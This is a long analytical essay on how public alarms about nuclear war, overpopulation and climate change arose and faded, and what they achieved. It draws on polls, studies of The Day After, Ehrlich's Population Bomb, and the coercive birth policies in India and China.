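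Campaigners against nuclear testing appealed to parents' concern for their children. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) introduced itself in 1957 with a large advertisement in the *New York Times*. A later advertisement showed Benjamin Spock, the country's most famous baby doctor, looking down with a furrowed brow at a small girl. In St Louis, scientists and volunteers began collecting children's milk teeth in 1958 to measure strontium-90, which the body stores much as it stores calcium. The survey eventually collected about 300,000 teeth, and its first results, published in 1961, showed that strontium-90 levels were rising. The survey was real research, and it also gave every family that mailed in a tooth a personal reason to follow the news about testing.

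The government also frightened people, usually for other purposes. It ran air-raid drills in schools, and during the Berlin crisis of 1961, after Kennedy's speeches prompted many worried requests, it distributed 35 million copies of a civil defence booklet. Officials were less happy about fear from other sources. At a cabinet meeting in December 1959, the civil defence director complained that *On the Beach*, a film in which doomed Australians choose suicide over death from radiation, made people feel hopeless and undermined his efforts to get them to prepare.

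In 1959, 64 per cent of Americans named war, "especially nuclear war", as the nation's most urgent problem, and late that year 77 per cent wanted the pause in nuclear testing to continue. Boyer has no doubt that the campaign strengthened opposition to testing. But he also reports that this opposition weakened when relations with the Soviet Union grew tense and surged when they improved. A frightening crisis could therefore reduce support for ending the tests.

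The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the Senate ratified in September 1963, ended American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere but allowed them to continue underground. It came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, which had given Kennedy and Khrushchev their own reasons to want an agreement. If the campaign had any effect, it is easiest to see in the treaty's scope, which covered the tests that contaminated milk but did not limit the arms race. Even this is uncertain, because the two governments' failure to agree on how to inspect underground tests could also explain why the treaty allowed them.

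### Why the fear faded after 1963

By 1965 only 16 per cent of Americans named war as the most urgent problem. In a 1969 Gallup poll that let people list two or three problems, 63 per cent mentioned Vietnam and 2 per cent mentioned nuclear war. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, disbanded in the spring of 1964 when only 25 came. Yet the United States carried out more nuclear tests in the five years after the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty than in the five years before it.

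Boyer finds two common explanations for the collapse in concern insufficient. One is "psychic numbing", the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton's term for deadening one's feelings about a threat too terrible to live with. The other is the influence of the armed forces and their contractors. Both were present throughout the Cold War, so neither explains the timing of the collapse. Rome makes the same objection to explaining environmentalism by affluence.

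Boyer offers five reasons instead. Treaties and better relations with Moscow made war seem less likely. Testing moved underground, so there were no more pictures of it and nobody found its traces in food. Enthusiasm for nuclear power improved the atom's image. Strategy became a specialty for experts, whose public doctrine was deterrence, the idea that the weapons existed so that nobody would use them. Finally, activists turned to Vietnam and the New Left, the radical student movement of the 1960s.

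He doesn't rank these explanations, but their dates help show which could have started the decline. Eugene Rabinowitch, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, was already writing about the changed mood in January 1964. That was a year before the major escalation in Vietnam, though a few students had begun to turn to the war. Nuclear power gathered momentum only in the mid-1960s, and the government publicized deterrence theory widely only after that. The treaty and the thaw therefore most likely started the decline, and the rest probably explain why it lasted so long. If so, the campaigners had helped win a treaty that removed their best evidence but left the weapons in place.

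SANE also made at least one avoidable mistake by alienating young activists. It worked through famous names, advertisements and friendly politicians, and one of its leaders later admitted that they "weren't looking for help from the youthful polloi". In 1960, after a senator accused it of harbouring communists, SANE expelled them and revoked the charter of its New York branch. Its student branch broke away. Thousands of students then organised their own marches, and after the treaty many joined Students for a Democratic Society, which assumed that officials in Washington were rational enough to avoid a nuclear war. A more welcoming SANE might have kept some of these students interested in the bomb, though it could hardly have competed with the Vietnam War for their attention.

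Outside the United States, the marches kept growing for a little longer. About 200,000 people joined Easter marches in thirteen countries in 1962, and by 1964 half a million people were marching in twenty countries. Then these marches dwindled too. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* attributes the decline partly to exhaustion after a decade of protest and partly to the belief that the nuclear crisis was over.

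### The freeze

The conditions that had kept Americans calm were disappearing by the late 1970s. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and NATO was planning to station new American missiles in Western Europe. In her 1980 "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", the defence analyst Randall Forsberg asked the two superpowers to simultaneously stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. People could understand the idea without learning the strategists' acronyms and support it without trusting the Soviet Union to follow an American example.

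On 12 June 1982, up to a million people, by organisers' and reporters' estimates, gathered in New York to demand a nuclear freeze. Powell's University of Chicago master's thesis, *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (2023), calls it the largest political demonstration in US history. That autumn, voters approved freeze proposals in most of the states that put one on the ballot.

Forsberg's proposal was deliberate and well designed, but she didn't have to persuade many people that it was a good idea. The freeze campaign gave a name and an outlet to an opinion that most people already held. Fiske cites a survey in which 77 per cent supported a mutual freeze, with little difference between men and women, young and old, or rich and poor, and reports that such support had held firm since 1945.

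Peace Magazine attributes the antinuclear movement's shift from revival to mass protest largely to the Reagan administration and its "loose talk of nuclear war". Huge movements appeared in the same years in Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. Japan, Australia and New Zealand saw the largest protest rallies in their history. This suggests a shared cause, such as the behaviour of the superpowers, more than the influence of one American document. However, Forsberg wrote her call before Reagan took office, so the campaign already had a specific demand when his officials began to alarm people.

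All this activity barely changed the salience of nuclear war, meaning how often ordinary people thought about it. In a *Newsweek* poll in the autumn of 1981, 18 per cent said they frequently thought and worried about nuclear war, and 47 per cent said they were concerned but tried to put it out of their minds. By March 1982 the figures were 19 and 49 per cent. Salience was low even though concern was high. In local surveys of the time, people in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three, and people in Chicago put it at one in two. Fiske compares the average American to a friend of hers who has a one-in-three chance of dying of cancer, is afraid when somebody asks, and otherwise seldom thinks about it.

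### Nuclear winter in a Sunday magazine

The astronomer Carl Sagan, famous for his television series *Cosmos*, tried to change this in the autumn of 1983 with a new scientific result. In 1971 the Mariner 9 spacecraft had reached Mars during a global dust storm and measured warmer air and a colder surface than usual, because the dust was blocking sunlight. Sagan and his colleagues began to ask whether dust from volcanoes, and later from nuclear explosions, could cool the Earth in the same way. In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that smoke from fires in cities, forests and oil fields during a nuclear war could at least halve the sunlight reaching the ground at noon. Sagan's group, called TTAPS after its members' initials, put dust and smoke into one model. In its baseline case, a 5,000-megaton war, sunlight fell to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures fell to −25 °C. The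 group gave the name nuclear winter to this cold and darkness, which would kill crops and livestock.

They told scientists and the public at almost the same time. Other scientists reviewed the work at an informal meeting in Cambridge in April 1983, and Sagan then submitted a paper to *Science* for publication in December. On Sunday 30 October he described the findings in *Parade*, a newspaper supplement with about 80 million readers. The next day he presented them in Washington to 500 participants, with 100 media representatives present and a satellite link to Soviet scientists in Moscow. A public relations firm, Porter Novelli, promoted the conference and found artists to paint the darkened Earth. Sagan also wrote about the policy implications in *Foreign Affairs*, a journal that officials read.

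Powell criticises the team for bypassing normal review in favour of publicity. This is a little harsh, given the April meeting and the paper already with *Science*, but *Parade*'s readers did get the conclusion weeks before most scientists could examine the published calculations. A more serious problem is that a later reappraisal didn't change the public's picture of nuclear winter. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the effects would be closer to a "nuclear fall", which could ruin harvests in many places but would probably not kill everyone. By then, the historian Paul Edwards observes, nuclear winter had a permanent place in the popular imagination. Hanson's complaint that nobody can withdraw a faulty norm seems to apply to frightening facts as well.

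This much publicity did not guarantee critical coverage either. David Rubin and Constance Cummings studied television news and found that the networks already assumed life would not survive a nuclear war, so they accepted further evidence uncritically and mostly ignored it.

Sagan also gave his readers very little to do. A box in the *Parade* article invited them to write one letter to Reagan and one to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, which the magazine would deliver. "We Can Prevent Nuclear Winter", his *Parade* article a year later, made recommendations only to governments. Powell sees a risk of despair in this approach and draws on a study of American high-school seniors between 1975 and 1984 by Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman. They found that worrying often about nuclear war was unrelated to believing that humanity would probably not survive. Students who worried often were more interested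 in politics than other students, while those who despaired were less interested.

### The Day After

Three weeks after the *Parade* article, on 20 November 1983, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on the area around Lawrence, Kansas. Brandon Stoddard of ABC had the idea, and he wanted the film's only political message to be that nuclear war is horrible. ABC distributed half a million viewing guides, and a peace group distributed another 200,000. The Bulwark's *The Day My Father Scared America* recounts that the White House and ABC together arranged a panel discussion to follow the film. Secretary of State George Shultz opened the discussion by defending deterrence. Overpeck (2012) traces how the film became news for weeks, using Daniel Boorstin's term "pseudo-event" for an event planned to generate coverage. Estimates of the audience range from over 80 million to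 100 million.

Researchers knew the broadcast date in advance, so dozens were ready to study the film's effects. *Before and After "The Day After"* (Adams, 1984) reports a national telephone survey on the evening of the broadcast, with 510 interviews before it and 418 after. The survey found no change in support for a mutual freeze, opposition to unilateral disarmament, or views of how likely and how severe a nuclear war would be. The one significant shift favoured Reagan. The share of respondents who refused to name either him or Walter Mondale, a rival for the presidency, as more likely to preside over a nuclear war rose from nearly 47 per cent before the film to 58 per cent afterwards.

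A survey of this size can miss small effects. For a question on which opinion is evenly divided, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups is

$$1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{510} + \tfrac{1}{418}\right)} \approx 0.065$$

or about six and a half percentage points. The shift on Reagan is larger than that. A change of three or four points in support for a freeze would probably have escaped notice, and so would any change that took longer than an evening. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, with Adams among the co-authors, also looked at what people did. They examined communications to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups, and concluded that the film had not mobilised a new crusade. They interpret the change in Reagan's favour as people rallying to their leader.

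*Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) reached a different conclusion after surveying households two weeks before the broadcast and the same respondents again afterwards. Nuclear war had become more salient to them, and their estimates of its probability had changed. They gave themselves less chance of surviving, were less keen to survive, and had less faith that their own political actions could help. Even so, more respondents intended to take part in antinuclear activity, especially among those who had watched the film. Steyaert (1985) had predicted the opposite, arguing that the film aroused fear without showing viewers a clear way to remove the threat.

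The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the polls that found no effect mostly asked about government policy, while Schofield and Pavelchak asked about feelings, expectations and intentions. Fiske reviewed the research and found the same division. More than a dozen studies, including Schofield and Pavelchak's early reports and one by Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman, found no effect on preferences about nuclear policy. But Feldman and Sigelman also found that viewers became more pessimistic about food supplies, medical care and rebuilding the country, and that less-educated viewers reported the largest increases in worry and in time spent thinking about nuclear war. The rise in the issue's salience faded within several weeks.

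The measured effect also depends on when the baseline was taken. Interviews on the evening of the broadcast came after weeks of publicity, so they could measure only what the film added. Schofield and Pavelchak took their baseline earlier, so their results included more of the publicity's effect, and many of the changes they found appeared in people who had not watched. They take this as evidence that the controversy had its own influence, but the news could equally explain it. Physics World notes that the United States began deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany at about that time. Comparing viewers with non-viewers does not settle the cause, because the two groups already differed before the broadcast. The thesis *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war* found no effects of exposure to the film, but did find that people who felt more control over political events were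 more likely to watch it.

Polls for *Time* magazine allow a rough comparison of the film with a real crisis. In June 1983, 51 per cent of respondents worried "a lot" about nuclear war. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and three weeks later the figure was 59 per cent. In December, after the nuclear winter theory had been publicised and *The Day After* had aired, it was 60 per cent. In another December poll, 18 per cent named nuclear war as the country's top concern, twice the average for the year. This fits the brief rise in salience that the other studies found. But 52 per cent named the economy, and the 18 per cent was far below the 1959 level, as far as differently worded questions can be compared.

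Fiske finds this unsurprising, because making an issue salient usually strengthens the reactions people already have. Most people already dreaded nuclear war and favoured a mutual freeze, so *The Day After* was unlikely to change their views much. The film also recommended no policy. Some viewers did telephone antinuclear groups, but mainly for information. Fiske's review found that activists differ from other people in thinking about nuclear war often and believing that citizens can help to prevent it. The film made viewers think about nuclear war more often for a few weeks but, if Schofield and Pavelchak are right, weakened their belief that they could help to prevent it.

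### Whether the protests moved Reagan

Early in Reagan's presidency, his administration alarmed people with its talk about nuclear war. In April 1982, as the freeze campaign was spreading, Reagan declared that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. In December 1987 he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which abolished a class of missiles that included those Europeans had marched against.

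Those who credit the movement can point out that White House officials regarded the freeze as a serious political threat and tried both to defeat it and to co-opt its appeal. If a president offers arms reductions to win voters back from a protest movement, he is responding to that movement, whatever he believes in private.

Historians such as Paul Lettow and Martin and Annelise Anderson argue that Reagan already wanted to abolish nuclear weapons for his own reasons, and that the protests were at most a nuisance. The events of 1983 offer some support for this view, since an estimated five million people demonstrated that autumn and the missiles arrived in Europe anyway. Reagan never accepted the freeze, and he won re-election easily in 1984. The 1987 treaty also required a Soviet leader willing to sign it, and Gorbachev came to power only in 1985.

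Reagan saw *The Day After* in advance at Camp David and wrote in his diary that it was powerfully done and left him "greatly depressed". The film is sometimes said to have converted him, and Mental Floss mentions longstanding speculation that it helped to sober political attitudes before the 1987 treaty. But the treaty came four years after the broadcast, and on the night the film aired, Reagan's own Secretary of State was still defending deterrence. Powell repeats a story that Reagan later telegraphed the director to say the film had played a part in the negotiations with Gorbachev. Powell has the story second hand, and it's too convenient to be strong evidence without the telegram.

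The movement most likely changed Reagan's language and gave him a political reason to negotiate sooner. If the historians are right about his convictions, it pushed him in a direction he was willing to go. This matches the reviews that Harris cites, in which movements rarely succeed without allies or favourable circumstances. David Meyer, who studies protest movements, calls the times activists have forced politicians to address nuclear weapons "modest wins" that took extraordinary effort. The freeze was probably one of these wins, although it might have brought negotiations forward by a few years or changed only a few speeches.

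### After 1987

The fear subsided after the treaty and the end of the Cold War, much as it had after 1963. This time people had better grounds for relief, because the two countries were dismantling weapons as well as signing agreements. Powell compiled 69 surveys from 1982 to 1994 that asked about the country's main concern. Economic worries ranked above nuclear war in every year, and the gap was small only in 1985.

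Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and the nuclear threats that came with it, put nuclear war back in the news. Two prominent films followed. *Oppenheimer* (2023), about the physicist who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, won the Academy Award for best picture. *A House of Dynamite* (2025) follows American officials in the minutes after an unidentified attacker launches a missile at Chicago.

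The work on *The Day After* suggests that a convincing test of whether a film about nuclear war changed opinion would require interviewing the same people before the publicity starts and again some weeks after the release, including people who didn't see the film. *Oppenheimer* opened seventeen months into the war in Ukraine, so a poll showing more fear in late 2023 than in 2021 would be weak evidence of the film's effect. Polls from 2025 and 2026 call for the same caution, because *A House of Dynamite* came out within months of the scheduled expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons.

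If the older results carry over, a successful film probably draws attention for a few weeks and does not change policy preferences. The newer films may well have had less effect. In 1983 a large part of the country watched the same film on the same evening and could talk about it the next morning, while audiences for a cinema or streaming release spread their viewing over months.

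## The population alarm of the 1960s and 1970s

Most people who warned of nuclear war gave no date for it, so the absence of one since 1945 does not refute them. The population alarm is easier to check. In May 1968 Paul Ehrlich, an entomologist at Stanford University, published *The Population Bomb*, a 95-cent paperback that became a best seller. It forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. No famine on that scale occurred, but in the same years several governments, worried about the same danger, pressed or forced millions of people into sterilisation.

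### The forecast

Ehrlich opened by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over. He wrote that no crash programme could now prevent the famines, and that nothing could prevent "a substantial increase in the world death rate". Growing more food might save many lives, he argued, but it would only delay the crisis unless governments also controlled births.

His argument starts with arithmetic. A country with 30 births and 10 deaths per thousand people each year grows by 2 per cent a year, so its population doubles in

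$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{0.02} \approx 35 \text{ years}$$

Ehrlich estimated that the world's population was doubling about every 37 years. At that rate, he calculated, there would be 100 people on every square yard of the planet in about 900 years. This shows that growth has to stop at some point, but not when, and Ehrlich conceded that 900 years was too far off to matter. He thought the next nine years would probably decide the outcome. The doubling times did not support his forecast for the 1970s, which depended on a separate claim that food production in poor countries was falling further behind population every year and would continue to do so.

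The case for his remedies depended on the forecast being certain. He wanted population control in the United States through incentives and penalties, "but by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". Abroad, he endorsed a version of the triage that William and Paul Paddock had proposed in *Famine—1975!*, which would deny food to countries that aid could not make self-sufficient. The Paddocks thought India was probably one of them. Withholding grain can look like a hard but responsible choice if a country will starve whatever anyone does, but it could cause the famine if the country has a fair chance of avoiding one.

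Ehrlich also gave his readers a plan for changing public opinion, the most explicit in any of the cases so far. He described himself as a part-time propagandist and thought changing attitudes mattered more than improving contraceptives. He urged readers to write a letter a day, since 30,000 people could produce ten million letters a year, and to threaten to boycott companies that advertised during television series about large families. He advised them to tell conservatives that overpopulation breeds communism and big government, and liberals that it widens the gap between rich and poor. He suggested that professors could end any lecture with a "commercial" for population control. MacAskill's rule that people should spread only messages they believe would not have stopped much of this, because Ehrlich probably believed nearly all of it.

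In a later edition, Ehrlich replaced "incentives and penalties" with "changes in our value system". He had come to put cultural change first, but he kept the clause about compulsion.

### How the book found its readers

The worry was much older than the book. As a student Ehrlich had read William Vogt's *Road to Survival*, a 1948 warning about overpopulation. The businessman Hugh Moore had issued a pamphlet called "The Population Bomb" in 1954, and his fund eventually distributed more than two million copies. John D. Rockefeller 3rd founded the Population Council in 1952, the same year the International Planned Parenthood Federation was founded, and both were promoting birth control in poor countries well before 1968. Foundations and wealthy individuals had therefore built organisations and supplied a slogan before most Americans had heard of Ehrlich.

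Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* describes how the book came about. Ehrlich's students told their parents about his lectures, which led to talks for alumni and then to local radio. David Brower, the executive director of the Sierra Club, asked him to write a book quickly, hoping it would influence the 1968 presidential election. Ehrlich and his wife, Anne, drafted it in about three weeks from his lecture notes. The publisher left her name off the cover because books by one author got more attention. The publisher and Brower also rejected the Ehrlichs' title, *Population, Resources, and Environment*, and used Moore's instead.

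Brower's plan failed. No major newspaper reviewed the book for four months, by which time the election campaign was nearly over. Ehrlich kept promoting it at scores or perhaps hundreds of events, and in February 1970 he appeared on *The Tonight Show*, Johnny Carson's late-night television programme. Thousands of viewers wrote in. Carson had him back in April, just before the first Earth Day, and Ehrlich talked for more than an hour to an audience of tens of millions.

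The book's copyright page suggests that its popularity grew gradually, although television is often credited with its success. Ballantine printed it three times in 1968 and seven times in 1969, including once a month from September to December. Stanford Magazine's *Book Review* (2023) puts three appearances by Ehrlich on Carson's show in the first three months of 1969, whereas Smithsonian magazine and Deseret News (2026) give February 1970. If the later date is right, demand was already growing before the show, and Carson greatly enlarged an audience that Ehrlich had begun to build through lectures and word of mouth.

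The book had sold more than two million copies by 1971, according to The Conversation, or roughly one for every hundred Americans. Sales and letters show that a large minority was very interested, but not how worried everyone else was or how much they thought about the issue.

Some readers did more than worry. Ehrlich helped found Zero Population Growth in 1968 and became its first president. The group later changed its name to Population Connection, as a member recalls in an article for the Rewilding Institute. In October 1969 the writer Stewart Brand organised a public fast for 60 people and suggested that anyone thinking of having a third child should go hungry for a week. Brand told Retro Report that not having children became fashionable among his friends, who thought it fine if people with children felt uncomfortable. Among these people, the alarm had begun to change a norm about family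 size as well as beliefs about the danger of population growth.

### The famines that did not come

Famines struck India, Bangladesh, Cambodia and parts of Africa in the 1970s. Smithsonian magazine cites a widely accepted count by the economist Stephen Devereux of four to five million deaths from starvation in that decade, most of them due to war. Even if "hundreds of millions" meant only two hundred million, the forecast was at least forty times too high. The world death rate fell from 12 per thousand people in 1968 to 8 in 2023, according to a hostile obituary in Reason, *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026). About one person in four was hungry when the book appeared, and about one in ten half a century later, although the population had more than doubled.

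Ehrlich complained that people quoted his scenarios as predictions, though he had told readers they were only possibilities. This is a fair defence of the book's imagined futures, but not of its opening page, where he wrote that famines *will* happen. In 1970 he also told CBS News that "the end" would come sometime in the next 15 years.

Another defence is that a warning can prevent the disaster it describes, in which case the forecast fails because people listened. To do this in the 1970s, the book would have had to reduce births or increase the food supply. Ehrlich wrote in 1969 that most of the people who would die in the coming cataclysm had already been born, so fewer births could hardly have helped in time.

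Improved seeds, fertiliser and irrigation did increase the food supply. But plant breeders had been developing the new wheat since the 1940s, with money from the Rockefeller Foundation, and Indian farmers were already sowing it when Ehrlich's book came out. Earlier, quieter worries about hunger helped prompt that research, but the book did not. The new varieties also don't excuse Ehrlich's forecast, because he had considered crash programmes to grow more food and said they would not prevent the famines.

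Ehrlich later called the fall in hunger a temporary reprieve. *The Population Bomb Revisited* (Ehrlich and Ehrlich, 2009) argues that the original book's basic message had become even more important. The Ehrlichs may be right about the strain people put on the environment, but that claim differs from the book's claim about the 1970s. Without the date, the message also loses much of the urgency that made the book sell.

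The backlash began before anyone could know the forecast had failed. In The Conversation, a historian of American population debates writes that many critics were savaging Ehrlich by the early 1970s, and that the book's impact was fleeting and perhaps harmful to the population movement. Many of them objected that he focused on the number of people rather than on how much they consumed. Opponents of environmentalism were still using the failed forecast as an example when Ehrlich died in March 2026. Down To Earth's *Paul Ehrlich, often called alarmist for dire warnings about human harms*, a much kinder obituary, also concludes that the book both popularised and polarised the American environmental movement.

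### India's sterilisation drive

In June 1975 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency, jailed opponents and suspended civil liberties. Her son Sanjay, who held no government post, made sterilisation one of his main causes. Many states required people to be sterilised before they could get water, electricity, ration cards, medical care or a pay rise. Teachers could expel pupils whose parents had not been sterilised. Smithsonian magazine reports more than eight million sterilisations "in 1975 alone", but the year is probably wrong, since official counts put the eight million in the twelve months to March 1977.

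Paul Ehrlich wrote that the United States should press India to sterilise every father of three or more children, and should send helicopters, vehicles, surgical instruments and doctors. He called this "coercion in a good cause". Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, objects to a scientific journal's tribute that called him a visionary, because his ideas for the future included this proposal.

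But the proposal came from Sripati Chandrasekhar, the Indian minister responsible for family planning. Ehrlich was endorsing it and complaining that the US government had not backed it. Indian officials were already worried about population before Ehrlich's book appeared. India had run a national family planning programme since 1952, and in 1959, as Ehrlich noted, its government predicted a serious gap between food and population by the mid-1960s.

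Foreign donors had more influence than Ehrlich did. The World Bank, the United Nations Population Fund and private organisations promoted and paid for programmes to reduce births in poor countries, and some of these programmes created incentives for abuse. In Egypt, Pakistan, South Korea and elsewhere, health workers' pay depended on how many contraceptive coils they inserted. Robert McNamara, the head of the World Bank, welcomed India's drive, saying that the country was moving "at long last" to deal with its population problem. As a powerful outsider, he might have objected but instead approved, though his approval does not show that donors ordered the coercion or that it would have stopped without them.

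Domestic politics best explains the timing. Chandrasekhar had made his suggestion in the 1960s, but sterilisation reached this scale only after the government had silenced the press and jailed the opposition. Gandhi lost heavily when she finally held an election in March 1977, partly because of anger about sterilisation. The international alarm probably made the drive easier to finance and to defend abroad, but the drive would probably have gone much the same without Ehrlich.

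### China and *The Limits to Growth*

China's one-child policy has a more direct link to Western warnings, through a different book, *The Limits to Growth* (1972). This report by Donella Meadows and colleagues was written for the Club of Rome, a private group of business people, scientists and officials. It used a computer model in which population, industry, food, pollution and natural resources affected one another. If growth continued unchanged, population and industry in the model usually overshot what the planet could support and then collapsed during the twenty-first century. Reason wrongly describes the projected collapse as "imminent".

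The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh argues in *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) that this way of thinking reached Beijing through Song Jian, a specialist in missile guidance. Song met European researchers working on models of this kind in 1978. He adapted their methods to China and produced projections that made a limit of one child per couple look scientifically necessary. The projections persuaded Chinese leaders, who were eager for policies with the authority of science after the Cultural Revolution.

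Martin Whyte, Wang Feng and Cai Yong stress in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (2015) that the Chinese state had already turned to coercive birth planning after 1970, while Mao was alive. They calculate that up to three-quarters of the fall in fertility since 1970 came before the one-child policy began in 1980, and they attribute most of the later fall to economic development.

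These accounts answer somewhat different questions, and both can be largely right. Chinese officials were already setting birth targets and punishing people who missed them, so they did not learn coercion from the Club of Rome. Greenhalgh's evidence helps more to explain why they moved from two children to one, and why so few experts could resist the change. If Song's projections tipped that decision, the borrowed models did a great deal of harm while making little difference to China's population. Smithsonian magazine estimates that there were possibly 100 million coerced abortions under the policy, though this figure is very rough. The Club of Rome had addressed its warning mainly to industrial countries, and its members had no say in how Song, a missile scientist in Beijing, would use it.

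### When raising the alarm does harm

*Democratising Risk*, by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp (2024), makes a general argument about this kind of harm, although it doesn't discuss population control. Cremer and Kemp study existential risk, and they direct the criticism at their own field. Their central concept is response risk, the danger that measures against a threat will do damage of their own. They argue that frightened societies let governments take emergency powers, which governments use to strengthen their authority and often keep. They call this the "Stomp Reflex". Greater threats seem to justify more extreme measures, so the threat of extinction seems to justify the most extreme.

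Cremer and Kemp's main example is nuclear weapons. The prospect of a sudden attack led the United States to give the president alone the power to launch, and to build a large system of official secrecy that did not clearly make anyone safer. They worry that existential risk could serve as a similar excuse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described worldwide surveillance, in which everyone wears cameras and microphones, as a possible defence against technologies that could destroy civilisation. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study that found more deaths in natural disasters where governments used more emergency provisions, after allowing for the disaster's severity. This evidence is weaker than the nuclear case, since badly run governments may both use emergency powers and handle disasters poorly.

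Cremer and Kemp add that a small group's values can be mistaken for everyone's. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes any future in which humanity never reaches technological maturity, so a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology would qualify, as extinction does. Cremer and Kemp think few people would accept this, and they want scholars to study what could kill people separately from which futures are best. They also want citizens' assemblies to judge proposed policies.

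Ehrlich's book shows how easily the two become mixed. He favoured a world population of one or two billion, and thought the ideal number would leave room for anyone who wanted to live as a hermit. He set the right to have many children against other rights, including hunting, fishing and silence. Part of what he presented as a biological limit was a comfortable visitor's reaction to a poor city. He wrote that he had come to feel overpopulation one hot night in a taxi in a crowded part of Delhi. Delhi then had about 2.8 million people, while Paris had about 8 million and a reputation for elegance. Sunita Narain, who heads a research centre in Delhi, told Smithsonian magazine that most of the city's new residents were migrants who had come for work.

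A defender of public campaigns can accept most of this and still reply that it counts more against particular remedies than against raising concern. Cremer and Kemp agree that most people would want to avoid extinction, so a campaign about extinction need not promote anyone's utopia. Their proposal also needs an informed public, because members of an assembly cannot weigh a danger they have never heard of. They report that people who deliberate about a risk often become more concerned and more willing to act. If experts spoke only to ministers, an even smaller group would make the decision. Doing nothing would also harm people if the warning turned out to be true.

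This reply seems right but incomplete, and India gives some support to both sides. The worst coercion came while Gandhi ruled by emergency powers, and voters removed her at the first opportunity, much as Cremer and Kemp would expect. But Ehrlich argued openly, in a democracy, for cutting off food aid to India and pressing its government to sterilise fathers. Cremer and Kemp rely partly on voters' self-interest to block extreme measures, but the Americans who read *The Population Bomb* would not have gone hungry or been sterilised themselves.

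## Concern about climate change since 1988

In June 1988, as drought and heat affected much of the United States, the NASA scientist James Hansen said in and after a congressional hearing that he was "99 percent certain" the greenhouse effect had arrived. Many climate scientists thought the evidence wasn't that strong yet, and a few rebuked him in public. Weart (2018), in *The Public and Climate*, credits a few outspoken scientists with making the public fully aware of the problem that summer. Hansen's warning has held up far better than Ehrlich's because the planet has continued to warm, but public concern has both risen and fallen since then.

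### The opinion record

Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S* reports on how much people worry about global warming or climate change, a question Gallup has asked since 1989. The Journalist's Resource's *Shifting public opinion on climate change* gives three of the earlier readings.

| Year | Americans who worry "a great deal" |
|---|---|
| 2004 | 26% |
| 2007 | 41% |
| 2010 | 28% |
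| 2011 | 25% |
| 2017 | 45% |
| 2020 | 46% |
| 2023 | 39% |
| 2026 | 44% |

Concern rose quickly around 2006, fell back by 2010 and then stayed mostly in the low to mid 30s until 2016. In this series the next rise had already happened by 2017, although people often date it to 2018 and 2019, when the school strikes began. The European Union's own surveys fit those later dates a little better. The share of people who called climate change a very serious problem rose from 74 per cent in 2017 to 79 per cent in 2019. Weart notes that opinion was similar across industrialised countries until the late 1990s, and that worry then grew stronger in most countries outside the United States.

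The level of concern depends heavily on the survey question. Nearly half of Americans expected to see catastrophic effects of climate change in their lifetimes (YouGov, 2026). Gallup found in 2026 that 64 per cent attributed warming more to human activity than to natural changes. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), by the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University, put the figure at 59 per cent. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) describes a Pew Research Center poll in which it was 48 per cent. Comparisons over time are therefore safest within a single survey series.

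These figures measure concern, but salience has been much lower. When Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, the environment as a whole rarely gets more than a few per cent. Even among environmental problems, climate change does not come first. UPI (2026) reports that more Americans worried a great deal about polluted lakes and rivers (50 per cent) and the environmental impact of AI data centres (46 per cent) than about climate change.

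Salience rose more clearly in Britain. By June 2019, about a quarter of people there named the environment as one of the country's top three issues, a record at the time.

### What moved the American figures

Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, tried to explain the rise and fall of public concern between 2002 and 2010. No pollster had asked the same question often enough, so they combined 74 surveys, with 14 questions and 84,086 respondents, into one quarterly index.

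They used a method that the political scientist James Stimson had developed for this problem. It ignores differences in level between questions and compares each question only with itself. In simplified form, if $x_{q,t}$ is the percentage giving the worried answer to question $q$ in quarter $t$, the index $I$ changes by the average ratio across questions:

$$\frac{I_t}{I_s} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q=1}^{n} \frac{x_{q,t}}{x_{q,s}}$$

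If one poll rises from 40 to 44 per cent (a ratio of 1.10) and another with tougher wording rises from 30 to 32 per cent (a ratio of about 1.07), the index rises by about 8 per cent. The full method gives more weight to questions that follow the common trend closely.

The index stayed between about 41 and 45 until the end of 2005. It climbed to about 53 by the third quarter of 2007, fell below 45 by the end of 2008, and rose again in the spring of 2009, when the House of Representatives was debating a climate bill. It soon returned to its old level.

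Brulle and his colleagues then looked for factors that moved with the index. The strongest was elite cues, which they measured by press statements from members of Congress, votes on climate bills and the number of hearings. Concern was higher when Democrats issued more statements calling for action, and lower when Republicans cast more anti-environmental votes. The economy came next, with concern falling as unemployment rose. Media coverage also mattered, but it mostly followed politicians and the economy. Major reports and articles in popular science magazines had a small effect, while ordinary scientific papers, droughts, floods, hurricanes and heat waves had no effect.

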